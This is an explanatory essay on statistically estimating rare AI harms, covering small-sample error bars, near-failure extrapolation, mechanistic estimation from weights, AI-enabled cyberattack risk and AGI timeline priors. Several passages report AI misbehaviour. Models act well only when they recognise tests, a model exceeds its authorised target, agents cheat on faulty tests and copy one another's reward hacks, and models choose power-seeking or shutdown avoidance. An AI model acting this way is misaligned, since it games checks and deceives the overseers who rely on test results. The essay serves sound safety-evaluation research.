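Many tests of language models have far fewer than 1,000 questions, and developers often calculate their error bars with a formula that fails on small samples. The formula relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), which states that the average of many independent results roughly follows a bell curve. For an observed failure rate f in n trials, it gives a 95 per cent interval of

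f ± 1.96 × √(f(1 − f)/n).

When a test finds no failures, f is zero and the interval has zero width. The formula then implies complete certainty, whether the test had 20 questions or 20 million.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommend Bayesian intervals with a uniform prior instead of the standard intervals based on the central limit theorem. They simulated 80,000 tests of 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions and checked how often each method's 95 per cent intervals contained the true success rate. The standard intervals contained it only 92.5 per cent of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer. The Bayesian intervals contained it close to 95 per cent of the time at every test size, as did intervals from Edwin Wilson's 1927 formula, which uses no prior.

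The simulation is good evidence against the standard formula but weaker evidence for the uniform prior, because Bowyer and colleagues drew the true rates from a uniform distribution, and any prior does well when the true rates follow it. They also tried populations of mostly good and mostly bad models, and found that the Bayesian intervals generally did no worse than the standard ones.

Rare harms are a much harder case for the uniform prior. Suppose that a model's true failure rate is 1 in 100,000. After 1,000 prompts without a failure, the prior's 95 per cent interval runs from about 1 in 40,000 to 1 in 272 if one cuts 2.5 per cent of the probability from each end, as Bowyer and colleagues did in their main experiments. The true rate is below this interval, and any failures would push the interval higher, so a test of 1,000 prompts would never produce a "95 per cent" interval that contains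 the true rate. Someone testing for a rare harm can avoid the problem by reporting only an upper limit, as the rule of three does.

### Differences between tests and real use

Developers have good reason not to draw their test prompts at random, because difficult requests expose more faults. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes tests that use such requests, some from real users and some from red-teamers, who deliberately try to make the model misbehave. But converting the results into failures per million uses requires knowing how common such requests are.

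A random sample of requests can miss the failures that attackers cause. If 1 request in 1,000 comes from an attacker, and attackers succeed 5 per cent of the time, they cause 50 failures per million requests, but a random test of 1,000 prompts has a 95 per cent chance of finding none of them. Attackers can also keep trying. A prompt with a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a harmful reply on each attempt has a 63 per cent chance of working at least once in 1,000 attempts, and a 95 per cent chance in 3,000. An estimate of the danger from a determined attacker would therefore have to count each whole attack, including all its attempts, as one trial.

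Testing on more prompts would not reveal the harmful behaviour of a model that behaves well only in tests. In his talk *Low probability estimation*, Jacob Hilton gave the example of a model that behaves well until it detects that the year is 2032. Its record before then could be perfect and still give no information about how it would behave afterwards.

Real models already show some signs of recognising tests. OpenAI tested whether models given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond their authorised target. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 48 per cent of the time without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. But in about half of the runs, Astra's written reasoning discussed how its work would be graded. The improvement may be real, but the test can't show how much of it would remain when Astra has no reason to expect a grader. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6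 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on the model's safety, OpenAI added a warning that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test would produce a clean record, so a clean record is not evidence against this kind of deception. Suppose someone starts with a 1 per cent suspicion that a model is deceptive in this way, and a uniform prior over its failure rate if it behaves the same everywhere. Under that prior, an ordinary model has only a 1 in 1,001 chance of passing 1,000 prompts without a failure, while a deceptive one is sure to pass. A clean record would then raise the suspicion from 1 to 91 per cent. Hardly anyone would accept this conclusion, and the fault lies with the uniform prior, which gives ordinary models far too low a chance of passing. If half of all ordinary models would pass, the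 suspicion rises only to 2 per cent, though a clean record on tests that the model can recognise can never lower it.

The count of failures can itself be wrong. AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, used a language model to look for cheating in its tests of AI systems' hacking skills. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that every model in the study tried to cheat. AISI describes its results as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some cases. When a monitor finds nothing, the rule of three applies only to failures that the monitor would have caught. If it catches half of all failures, the upper limit on the failure rate after 1,000 prompts with no detected failures is 0.6 per cent, rather than the usual 0.3 per cent.

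### Agents that copy one another

Developers increasingly use language models as agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision and often share their work with other agents. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied whether cheating spreads among them. Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests was faulty and would fail correct code. An agent could act honestly by submitting correct code anyway or reporting the fault, or it could cheat by writing code to pass the faulty test, which the instructions forbade.

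When agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated, compared with 33 per cent in the first round of teamwork, before any agent had seen a teammate's work. Vaid found that the increase came from one sentence in the teams' instructions, a statement that code would be accepted if it passed the tests the agents could see. Thirty of 68 single agents cheated when their instructions included this sentence, and 4 of 68 team agents cheated when theirs did not. A small change in wording can therefore make the cheating rate in one test a poor predictor of the rate in another, even when the model and the rule against cheating stay the same.

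Seeing another agent cheat had a larger effect. When a teammate's cheat appeared as accepted in the shared record, 94 per cent of the agents who saw it also cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting cheats did not stop other agents from copying them. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing these cheats, which were nearly always labelled as rejected.

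Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours. One agent in each network cheated on purpose. On the first problem, where honest agents gave no warnings, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11 per cent in the first round after the cheat appeared to 30 per cent three rounds later. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. Part of that gap could have other causes, because the neighbours who cheated after the first one were not chosen at random. The experiments that changed only the label on a cheat are better evidence that agents respond to what they see.

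On the second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated. Laplace's rule gives three different estimates from this result, depending on what counts as a trial. If each agent is a trial, the chance that the next one cheats is 1 in 3,057. If agents in a network tend to cheat together, it makes more sense to count each network as a trial, and the chance of cheating in the next network is about 1 in 14. If the problem determines whether cheating spreads, there has been only one trial, and the chance of cheating on another problem is 1 in 3. The results of the first problem suggest that 1 in 3,057 is far too low for agents facing a new problem.

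Test questions can also depend on one another, for example when several refer to the same passage. In simulations of such tests, Bowyer and colleagues got reliable intervals only from a Bayesian method that allowed for the grouping. A record with no failures gives little help in deciding how much dependence to assume, because it can't show whether failures cluster. That evidence has to come from experiments like Vaid's. So far these experiments cover only programming problems with one faulty test, and in most of them the experimenter planted the first cheat.

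Models also differed widely. When agents saw one accepted cheat, 96 per cent of those running gpt-5.6-luna cheated, compared with 58 per cent of those running the related gpt-5.6-terra. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where an accepted cheat was in view. This ranking may not hold in other settings, since Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than one of OpenAI's. Because the differences are so large, other models' records are a poor basis for an informative prior. A prior that allowed for the whole spread would carry only about as much weight as one imaginary trial, less than the two in Laplace's prior.

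### Extrapolating from near failures

A simple count treats every harmless reply alike, even if the model came close to giving a harmful one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), by Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, describes a method that also uses these near failures. A model's replies vary at random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal 999 times and dangerous instructions once. The paper calls a prompt's chance of producing a harmful reply its elicitation probability. The method forecasts how high this probability will be for the riskiest prompt in a much larger set than the one tested.

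1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each test prompt. One can generate many replies and count the harmful ones, or read off the probability that the model gives to one particular harmful answer.
2. Turn each p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which spreads out the very small probabilities.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each, find the fraction of prompts that score at least as high, and plot the logarithm of that fraction against the score. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that these points should lie close to a straight line.
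4. Extend the line to smaller fractions, such as 1 prompt in 100,000.

For example, suppose the riskiest of 100 prompts has a 1 in 10⁸ chance of producing a harmful reply, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 1 in 10⁴ chance. The exponent halves from 8 to 4. A straight line on the plot means it should halve again with each tenfold increase in the number of prompts, so the forecast is 1 in 100 for the riskiest of 10,000 prompts and 1 in 10 for the riskiest of 100,000. A developer who ran each of the 1,000 prompts once would almost certainly have seen no failures and no sign of this trend.

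Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 requests for each substance. They made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000 requests and compared them with results for up to 90,000 other requests. The forecasts for the riskiest request were wrong by a factor of about 50 on average, measured on a logarithmic scale. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, was wrong by a factor of about 250. The new method underestimated the risk 34 per cent of the time, and the simpler one did so 72 per cent of the time.

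The forecasts were wrong by a factor of 50 on average, but the errors varied widely. For 72 per cent of the forecasts, the error was less than a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same set of forecasts, the remaining 28 per cent must have been wrong by a factor of about 3,000 or more on average. The average difference between forecast and result was less than two percentage points, so most of the largest errors probably involved extremely small probabilities.

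The method did better at forecasting what share of prompts will regularly produce a harmful reply when none in the sample has, which is closer to the question that Laplace's rule answers. Its average error was a factor of six or seven, while the simpler method was wrong by a factor of thousands. The method also worked for forecasting how often a developer's standing instructions would lead a model to choose options such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown, with an average error of about a factor of 11. Those tests used multiple-choice questions, and a model may choose differently when acting as an agent.

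Like the erosion of the Shuttle's O-rings, a high elicitation probability is a warning sign that appears before a failure. But Jones and colleagues assume that the test prompts and the real ones come from the same source. They did not study attackers who adapt to the model, or users who find new uses for it. Their largest forecasts covered about 1,000 times as many prompts as the test, whereas a widely used model may receive billions. The straight line is also fitted to only ten points, so the sample could miss a rare kind of prompt that works in a completely different way. For example, a model that starts misbehaving only in 2032 might have an elicitation probability close to zero on every test prompt.

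### Estimates from inside the network

An account of how a language model's internal calculations produce or prevent a harmful reply would be the equivalent of an astronomer's knowledge of the sunrise. Those calculations depend on the model's weights, the numbers that the developer adjusts during training, and the developer can inspect every one. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an American non-profit, are trying to use the weights to estimate the chance of events too rare to appear in a sample.

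Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, began with a simple version of the problem. They asked how often a small language model, given random inputs generated by a fixed rule, would rank a particular token as the most likely to come next. The probabilities ranged from about 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion. The models had one to four layers, far fewer than commercial models, and needed so little compute that Wu and Hilton could run them billions of times to find the correct probabilities.

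Researchers have compared two ways to estimate how often a language model produces a rare token. Importance sampling searches for inputs that produce the token, then corrects for the search. If the search makes an input 10,000 times as common as normal, each occurrence counts as 1/10,000 of a case. Activation extrapolation uses the activations, the numbers that pass between the network's layers when it runs. One version splits each set of activations into two parts, one that affects whether the model produces the token and one that does not, and recombines parts from different inputs. From 65,536 real runs it can make over 4 billion combinations, some of which may produce the token even if no real run did.

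Importance sampling gave better estimates than recombining activations, and both beat ordinary sampling. But importance sampling has to find at least one input that produces the rare token. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) reports that for the rarest tokens, importance sampling often finds none and returns an estimate of zero. Recombining activations avoids this, but its estimates tend to be too high because it treats the two parts as independent when they may not be.

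Parulekar and Liu developed an alternative that divides a rare event into a series of more common steps. If a tenth of all activations come some way towards producing the token, a tenth of those come closer, and so on through six steps, the probability is (1/10)⁶, or one in a million. At each step the method discards the activations that fall short and generates variations on the rest. When overestimates and underestimates counted equally, it beat the recombination method on models with one and four layers and roughly tied with it on a model with two. When underestimates counted much more heavily, the recombination method could perform better because its estimates were too high. A safety inspector might reasonably prefer overestimates, just as a regulator might accept a pessimistic prior.

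All these methods still run the network on sampled inputs. In 2025 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) set itself the goal of doing better than random sampling by working from the weights alone, as it explains in *Competing with sampling* (2025). The idea behind this goal conflicts with Laplace's rule. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one of ARC's researchers warns against ever assuming that a model does well on average because it did well on 100 random inputs.

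The post illustrates the difference with a problem about whole numbers below 2³⁰, roughly a billion. Each number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average score. Suppose someone checks 1,000 numbers and their scores add up to 40. Ordinary sampling divides 40 by 1,000 and estimates an average of 0.04. ARC's approach starts from a theoretical reason to expect an average of zero, and treats the unchecked numbers as unrelated to the checked ones. It therefore divides 40 by 2³⁰, which gives about 0.00000004. This estimate could be badly wrong if the scores follow a pattern that the theory doesn't include, and someone would then have to find the pattern and add it to the calculation.

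ARC has made this work for simple networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies multilayer perceptrons, or MLPs, in which each layer multiplies its inputs by a table of weights and applies a simple function to the results. The method starts with the distribution of the inputs and estimates the distribution of the activations layer by layer, without running the network on any actual input. It tracks the activations' averages, how they vary together, and how their distribution departs from a bell curve.

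To test the method on rare events, Wu and colleagues asked how often an output would exceed a high threshold. They estimated probabilities as low as about 1 in 570,000 with a typical error of under 30 per cent, using about as much computation as 5,695 random samples. At that probability, 5,695 samples have a 1 per cent chance of containing any output above the threshold. Someone who saw none and applied Laplace's rule would estimate 1 in 5,697, about 100 times too high. The method beat the alternatives until the probability fell to almost 1 in 57 million.

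But these networks were untrained, so their weights were random. Training creates patterns in the weights that the method's approximations can miss. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the result to the first step of a proof by induction, with the harder step still to come. The researchers hope to record the patterns as training creates them and use them in the calculation. AIcrowd, which is running a contest with ARC to improve the methods for untrained networks, calls the task for trained ones "remarkably hard". Even among untrained networks, the most detailed version of the method did worse than sampling on those with eight hidden layers.

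The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has therefore so far provided a much weaker basis for prediction than celestial mechanics provides for the sunrise. Astronomers have a tested theory of the actual solar system, while ARC's best results are for networks that do nothing useful. Researchers can see every weight in a network, whereas astronomers may not have found every stray body near the Earth, but seeing the weights is different from understanding what they do together. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be disguised so well that reading it reveals nothing beyond what running it would. ARC accepts that a network disguised in this way would defeat an analysis of its finished weights, a problem astronomers don't face because nothing has shaped the planets' orbits to mislead them. This is another reason for wanting to follow the training from the start.

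Even a complete theory of a trained network would give the chance of harm only for a specified distribution of inputs. Someone would still have to find out what people ask and how attackers behave, and keep that information up to date. Developers can estimate how often current models fail in ordinary ways by counting failures and extrapolating from near failures, provided that the test prompts resemble real ones. These estimates may be misleading if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, but no existing method can reliably calculate the failure rate from the model's weights instead.

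## Large cyberattacks after a jump in AI capability

A language model can also do harm by helping users who want to attack others. The damage then depends on how many such users there are and how much the model helps them. If the model becomes much more capable, a long safe record may be a poor guide to what happens next. Knowledge of the mechanism is a reason to raise the risk estimate for cyberattacks in 2026, as it was for the Shuttle's O-rings, although it lowered the estimate for the sunrise.

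### A billion-dollar attack

Cyberattacks happen constantly, so counting the large ones requires a threshold. Two American state laws on advanced AI, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both address risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*). We can therefore define the event as a single cyberattack that causes more than $1 billion in damage and would not have done so without AI. We need the last condition because attackers increasingly use AI, even if only for minor tasks such as correcting the spelling in an email.

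This definition leaves out most of the harm that AI could do through cybercrime. Anterola and colleagues use an estimate of about $500 billion for yearly global losses from cybercrime, with a 90 per cent interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* discusses whether a 10 per cent increase due to AI should count as severe. Such an increase would be about $50 billion a year, but it could consist entirely of small frauds, none near the threshold.

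It is hard to be sure that no such attack has happened. Halstead and Righetti's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (2026) says that the most damaging cyberattacks ever were plausibly WannaCry and NotPetya, two worms (malicious programs that spread between computers by themselves) released in 2017. They estimate the damage at about $1 billion and $10 billion respectively. Both worms came before modern language models, and the paper was written after the jump in capability of April 2026. If they are right, no AI-enabled attack had clearly passed the threshold by the time they wrote. It is only an assumption that none did in the rest of 2026, because damage is hard to estimate and AI's role in an attack may never become known.

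### What changed in 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at hacking that the company did not offer it to the public. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, access to the model so that they could secure their own software. The programme began with about 50 partners, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more on 2 June. A week later the company released Claude Fable 5, which Clyde & Co's *AI-powered cyber threats* (2026) describes as a model of the same class for general use, with additional safeguards. Anthropic continued to restrict the Mythos models.

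The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June. Its report, *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), separates two skills an attacker needs: finding a flaw in software and writing an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of the flaw. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure exploit writing, and found Mythos Preview about 7 months ahead of the previous trend (90 per cent interval 3 to 13 months).

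The evidence about finding flaws was less clear. The number of serious flaws recorded by 21 large organisations was 142 per cent above its 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in credits to the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with equal funding. In the heavily audited software curl, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

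British government tests also support this. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. In February 2026, AISI had estimated that the length of hacking tasks a model could complete reliably, measured by how long they take a human expert, was doubling every 4.7 months, down from its estimate of 8 months three months earlier. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded even that faster trend.

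### Restarting the count

Suppose that no billion-dollar AI-enabled attack had happened by early December 2026. That would be 48 months without such an attack since the release of ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and under Laplace's rule the chance of one in the next month would be 1/50.

For most of those 48 months, AI models were poor at writing exploits. A billion-dollar attack needs someone willing to launch it, a flaw in widely used software, a working exploit and a way to spread. If AI could not supply the exploit, a month without such an attack is almost no evidence about how many people would use a working exploit if they had one.

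A long record without an attack can quickly stop being a good guide to risk. In April 2017, a group called the Shadow Brokers published powerful exploits that the US National Security Agency had developed, and the worms WannaCry and NotPetya both used them within two months. An analyst who applied Laplace's uniform prior to ten years without such a worm, counted in months, would have put the chance of one in the next two months at 2/123, or 1.6 per cent. Someone who knew that a lack of such exploits had been the main obstacle would have had good reason to ignore that figure.

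Applying Laplace's rule only to the months since AI capability jumped gives a result that depends on when the jump happened, which is debatable. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* points out that models already had sophisticated hacking skills in 2025 and that Claude Opus 4.6 brought a notable jump in February 2026.

| Start of the count | Event-free months | Chance in the next month | Chance in the next year |
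|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | 48 | 1/50 (2%) | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 10 | 1/12 (8%) | 52% |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 8 | 1/10 (10%) | 57% |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | 6 | 1/8 (12.5%) | 63% |

The 1/8 in the bottom row is no more trustworthy than the 1/50 in the top one. Restarting the count also restores the uniform prior, which on the day of Fable 5's release gave a 1/2 chance of a billion-dollar attack within a month and a 12/13 chance within a year. After six months without such an attack, the monthly estimate is still as high as 1/8 mainly because it started at 1/2. An analyst who restarted the count with every important new model would reset the estimate to 1/2 several times a year, regardless of how safe the models turned out to be.

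Even June may be too early to start the count. Halstead and Righetti note that when they wrote, nobody had publicly released a version of Mythos without strong safeguards, so most attackers still lacked its full abilities. If the count should start only when attackers get those abilities, there are no relevant months yet and the rule gives 1/2. The estimate would then be highest because the people who might misuse the abilities didn't have them yet.

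Giving the old months partial weight, as with the sunrises, avoids these jumps. If each of the 42 months before June counts as a quarter of a recent month, the rule gives 1 in 18.5, and if each counts as a tenth, it gives about 1 in 12. But someone who knows enough about how AI changed things to choose the fraction can estimate the risk more directly.

### Attackers, attempts, success and damage

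A causal model breaks the risk into parts and asks how AI changes each one. For a billion-dollar attack, the expected number per year is

attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × share of successes that cause over $1 billion.

If this product is r, and attacks happen independently, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − e⁻ʳ.

As an invented example, suppose that 100 groups each make two serious attempts a year, that 1 per cent of attempts succeed, and that 1 per cent of successes cause over $1 billion in damage. Then r is 0.02, and the yearly chance is 2 per cent. Suppose AI then doubles the number of groups, lets each make three attempts a year, and raises the success rate to 1.4 per cent. None of these changes is dramatic, but together they multiply r by 4.2 and raise the yearly chance to 8 per cent.

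That is about 1 in 143 per month, well below both 1/8 and 1/50. So if an estimate starts from a realistic rate of large attacks, knowledge of the mechanism can raise it fourfold and still leave it lower than Laplace's. These inputs are invented, and real ones might give a much higher figure. A few quiet months would also change this estimate less than Laplace's. If the analyst treats the new rate as though it came from observing one attack in 11.9 years, six months without an attack lower it only to one in 12.4 years.

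### From benchmark scores to probabilities

SaferAI, a French non-profit, has tried to estimate these inputs by asking experts what a model's test results imply for real attacks. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) reports a small trial on the step of an attack in which a criminal group creates and deploys malicious software inside a large company.

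1. They told the experts that the group had a 25 per cent chance of completing this step without AI. The figure came from professional forecasters.
2. They chose five tasks from Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles. The fastest human teams had needed from 7 minutes to five and a half hours to solve them.
3. For each task, they asked how likely the group would be to succeed if it had a model for which this was the hardest solvable task.
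4. The experts gave an estimate, discussed it in one of two groups, and then revised it. Each task took 15 minutes.

The estimates were 30 to 35 per cent with the models of early 2025 and 40 to 65 per cent with a model that could solve the hardest tasks, which would multiply the risk of the whole attack by 1.6 to 2.6 if nothing else changed. The experts disagreed about what the puzzles showed. On the second-hardest task, one group's final estimates were 55 to 60 per cent, because its members thought such a model would greatly help criminals with limited skills. The two members of the other group who answered both gave 33 per cent, because real attacks are messier than puzzles. Only seven experts finished all the questions, and Murray and colleagues discarded the answers of two who had misunderstood them.

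By June 2026, Epoch AI had judged that Mythos Preview had essentially reached the top of Cybench's scale, so the experts' figure for a hypothetical model became relevant to a real one within about a year. Cybench also can no longer distinguish Mythos Preview from stronger models, so an estimate based on it would stay the same however much further models improved.

Later in 2025, SaferAI extended the method to whole attacks in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Barrett et al., 2025). The paper presents nine models, ranging from an amateur's fraudulent emails to sabotage of infrastructure and espionage by the most capable states. Each model divides an attack into steps that must all succeed, multiplies their probabilities, and combines the result with the number of attackers, their attempts and the damage. To track uncertainty, a computer repeatedly draws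 values from the range each expert considers plausible.

Nine human experts estimated AI's effect in only one of these models, a model of ransomware attacks on small businesses, in which criminals lock a company's data and demand payment. Their work took eight weeks and cost $10,000, according to SaferAI's *Quantitative AI risk assessment*. For the other eight models, Barrett and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different experts.

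They compared the two methods on the ransomware model. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 per cent of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70 per cent lower. Multiplying the quantities magnifies these differences, so if three are each 70 per cent lower, their product is 97 per cent lower. The human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was in some cases more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate. It was also very skewed, with a few extreme possibilities pulling the average above the middle half of the distribution.

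The AI systems of late 2025 increased the risk in most of the nine models, with the largest increase for fraudulent emails. The risk fell in two models, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, partly because the simulated experts thought AI tools might get in the attackers' way. The simulated experts also gave narrower ranges than the original data, which cut off the extreme losses and lowered the average, so this part of the fall is not evidence about the actual risk of espionage or ransomware. Barrett and colleagues call their results illustrative and warn against treating them as forecasts.

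The models also estimate average yearly losses, which do not determine the chance of a billion-dollar attack. An average loss of $500 million a year could come from 1,000 attacks costing $500,000 each, or from a 5 per cent chance of a single $10 billion attack. Only the second case involves the event defined above. Barrett and colleagues accept that extreme losses need separate modelling.

### The case of worms

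Halstead and Righetti studied extreme losses directly, asking what would happen if AI helped more people write "elite exploits" like those the Shadow Brokers leaked. These exploits spread without anyone clicking on a link and give an attacker control of widely used software. Halstead, Righetti and most of the people they surveyed thought that writing such an exploit was much harder than any other part of making a destructive worm.

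Cybersecurity experts and forecasters with strong track records estimated the chance that a worm would cause at least $10 billion in damage in 2026, with and without a jump in AI capability. In the scenario with the jump, a quarter of moderately skilled hackers could produce an elite exploit in three months of full-time work, using models without safeguards that anyone could download. The median estimate was roughly three times as high in that scenario.

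The effect of tripling the risk depends on the base rate. If NotPetya was the only such worm in the 28 years from 1998 to 2025, Laplace's rule gives a yearly chance of 2/30, or 1 in 15, and tripling it gives 1 in 5. NotPetya is a large part of why people study these worms, so an analyst might leave out 2017, as Price left out the first sunrise. The rule then gives 1/29, and tripling it gives about 1 in 10. The base rate comes from the past and the multiplier from experts' knowledge of the mechanism, and neither requires assuming a 1 in 2 chance of disaster in the first month.

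The multiplier is uncertain too. Each round of the survey had only 17 to 21 respondents, and they disagreed widely about how willing states would be to release such worms and how skilled middling hackers are. Halstead and Righetti also used a causal model to estimate the extra damage from the first major worm, at roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year. The survey and the model give the same order of magnitude, but this agreement is weaker support because the respondents had already read an earlier version of the same report.

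The survey ended in January 2026, before Mythos Preview. The median expert expected AI to give hackers this ability in 2031, and the median forecaster expected it in 2029. Halstead and Righetti now think both dates look too late. They do not think publicly available models had reached this level, but they find it hard to rule out that a freely downloadable model as capable as Mythos would reach it.

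### Defenders and missing data

Defenders have the same technology. By June, Project Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and one partner, Palo Alto Networks, reported that AI models had done a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks. SaferAI's models leave out defenders' response, so they may overstate the risk. In the invented example above, AI multiplied the number of billion-dollar attacks by 4.2, so defenders would have to prevent about three-quarters of the attacks that would otherwise succeed to return the risk to its original level.

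Defenders still have to fix the flaws they find, and Clyde & Co points to companies with old systems and long lists of repairs still to make. *A Mythos moment?* (2026), from the Bank for International Settlements, concludes that AI strengthens both attack and defence but that the costs may favour attackers. Most of Halstead and Righetti's respondents thought that a four-month head start for defenders would reduce the risk from worms, though several doubted it would be long enough. Glasswing's first partners had about two months before Fable 5's general release, although the model's safeguards gave them some further protection.

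Hidden attacks affect both the count and the causal model. Victims often keep quiet to protect their reputations, and attackers rarely publicise their failures. If only half of these attacks became known, the 1/50 probability for the next month would double to 1/25. The causal model also needs data on failed attempts, which are even harder to find.

A reader of SaferAI's post argued that experts should estimate the total damage directly. If attacks became very profitable, many more people would attempt them, and if losses became severe, companies and governments would intervene. A model that multiplies separate estimates misses both effects. SaferAI answered that experts find narrow questions easier, and that two people who estimate the total may be imagining different attacks. It hopes to use both methods and compare the results. This seems sensible because experts who agree on every step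 can still be wrong about how the steps combine, and because the correction for a possible flaw in the argument applies to these models as it did to NASA's.

SaferAI has not yet checked its models against real incidents. It could do so before a billion-dollar attack happens, because the models also predict how many attackers there are, how often they try and how often they succeed. Anthropic has published some data of this kind in a study of 832 accounts that it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The study covers only users whom Anthropic caught, and it ends just before Mythos Preview. A similar count for the following year could show whether attempts had become more common or more skilful, even if there had still been no billion-dollar attacks.

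## The arrival of human-level AI

Estimates of the largest harms from AI often depend on when AI as capable as people will arrive. The chance that such AI does great damage this century is the chance that it arrives in time multiplied by the chance that it does great damage if it arrives. Past research gives some evidence about the first chance. Researchers have been trying to build such a machine since 1956, when a summer workshop at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire launched the field, and they have not succeeded. In Laplace's formula, a year of research without success counts the same as a year without an accident.

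The most detailed criticism of this calculation is in Tom Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), a report for the American grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). The report defines artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual name for human-level AI, as one or more programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

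### Even odds in the first year

Davidson counts 64 years of failure up to the end of 2020. Laplace's rule then gives a 1/66 chance of AGI in 2021 and, by the formula m/(n + m + 1), a 16/81 chance, or 20 per cent, by the end of 2036. Six more years without AGI bring the count to 70 by the end of 2026. The rule then gives a 1/72 chance of AGI in 2027 and an even chance by the end of 2097.

None of these figures looks absurd, but those the same rule gives for the start of the record do. In 1956 it would have given a 1/2 chance of AGI within a year and a 10/11 chance (91 per cent) within ten. Even the optimistic organisers of the Dartmouth workshop hoped only for a significant advance in one summer. Jeffreys's prior does little better, giving 82 per cent for the first ten years. As Davidson points out, people already knew in 1956 that ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first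 year, and the uniform prior leaves this knowledge out.

Under the uniform prior, the 64 years of failure are the only reason to doubt that AGI will arrive next year. Someone who also had good reason for doubt at the start would have a lower estimate today, so the years of failure do not correct the mistake.

### Davidson's four inputs

Davidson's replacement keeps Laplace's method but uses other beta distributions as the prior. The forecasts are for an imaginary person who went into isolation in 1956 and has since learned only two things each year: how much effort went into AI research, and whether AGI existed yet. Davidson calls the prior "semi-informative" because it draws on common sense and the history of technology, but on nothing about how AI works. It has four inputs, with the values from the simple calculation in brackets:

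- the first-trial probability (1/2)
- the number of "virtual successes", which is the parameter a of the beta distribution (1)
- the start date, before which failures do not count (1956)
- the definition of a trial (one calendar year).

With one virtual success, the first-trial probability is 1/(1 + b). After n failures, the chance of success on the next trial is

1/(n + 1 + b),

and the chance of success within the next m trials is m/(n + m + b). Setting b to 1 gives Laplace's rule. Davidson prefers a first-trial probability of 1/300, so b is 299. The chance of AGI in 2021 is then 1/364, and the chance by 2036 is 16/379, or 4.2 per cent, about a fifth of Laplace's figure.

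The formula also shows when Laplace's rule is good enough. If n is much larger than b, the choice of b hardly matters, because the wait has already lasted far longer than initially expected. AI research has not reached that point if b is 299 and n is 70. Davidson gives the similar example of a building that has stood for a month. Laplace's rule gives it an even chance of falling within about another month, although most buildings last for years.

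The number of virtual successes controls how much each failure lowers the estimate. If the first-trial probability is 1/100 and a century of research fails, the yearly chance falls to 1/200 with one virtual success, to 1/1,100 with a tenth of one, and to only 1/110 with ten. Davidson finds the second drop too large and the third too small, and prefers a value between a half and one. The choice is a matter of taste, but it has little effect when the first-trial probability is low. At 1/300, switching from one virtual success to a half lowers the forecast for 2036 from 4.2 to 3.6 per cent.

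The start date also matters little to Davidson's estimate. The count could begin in 2000, roughly when a billion dollars could first buy a computer with about the power of a human brain. That would raise Laplace's estimate for 2036 from 20 to 43 per cent, but Davidson's only from 4.2 to 4.8 per cent. Davidson assumes that success was unlikely in any given year, so a few more decades of failure lower the estimate only slightly.

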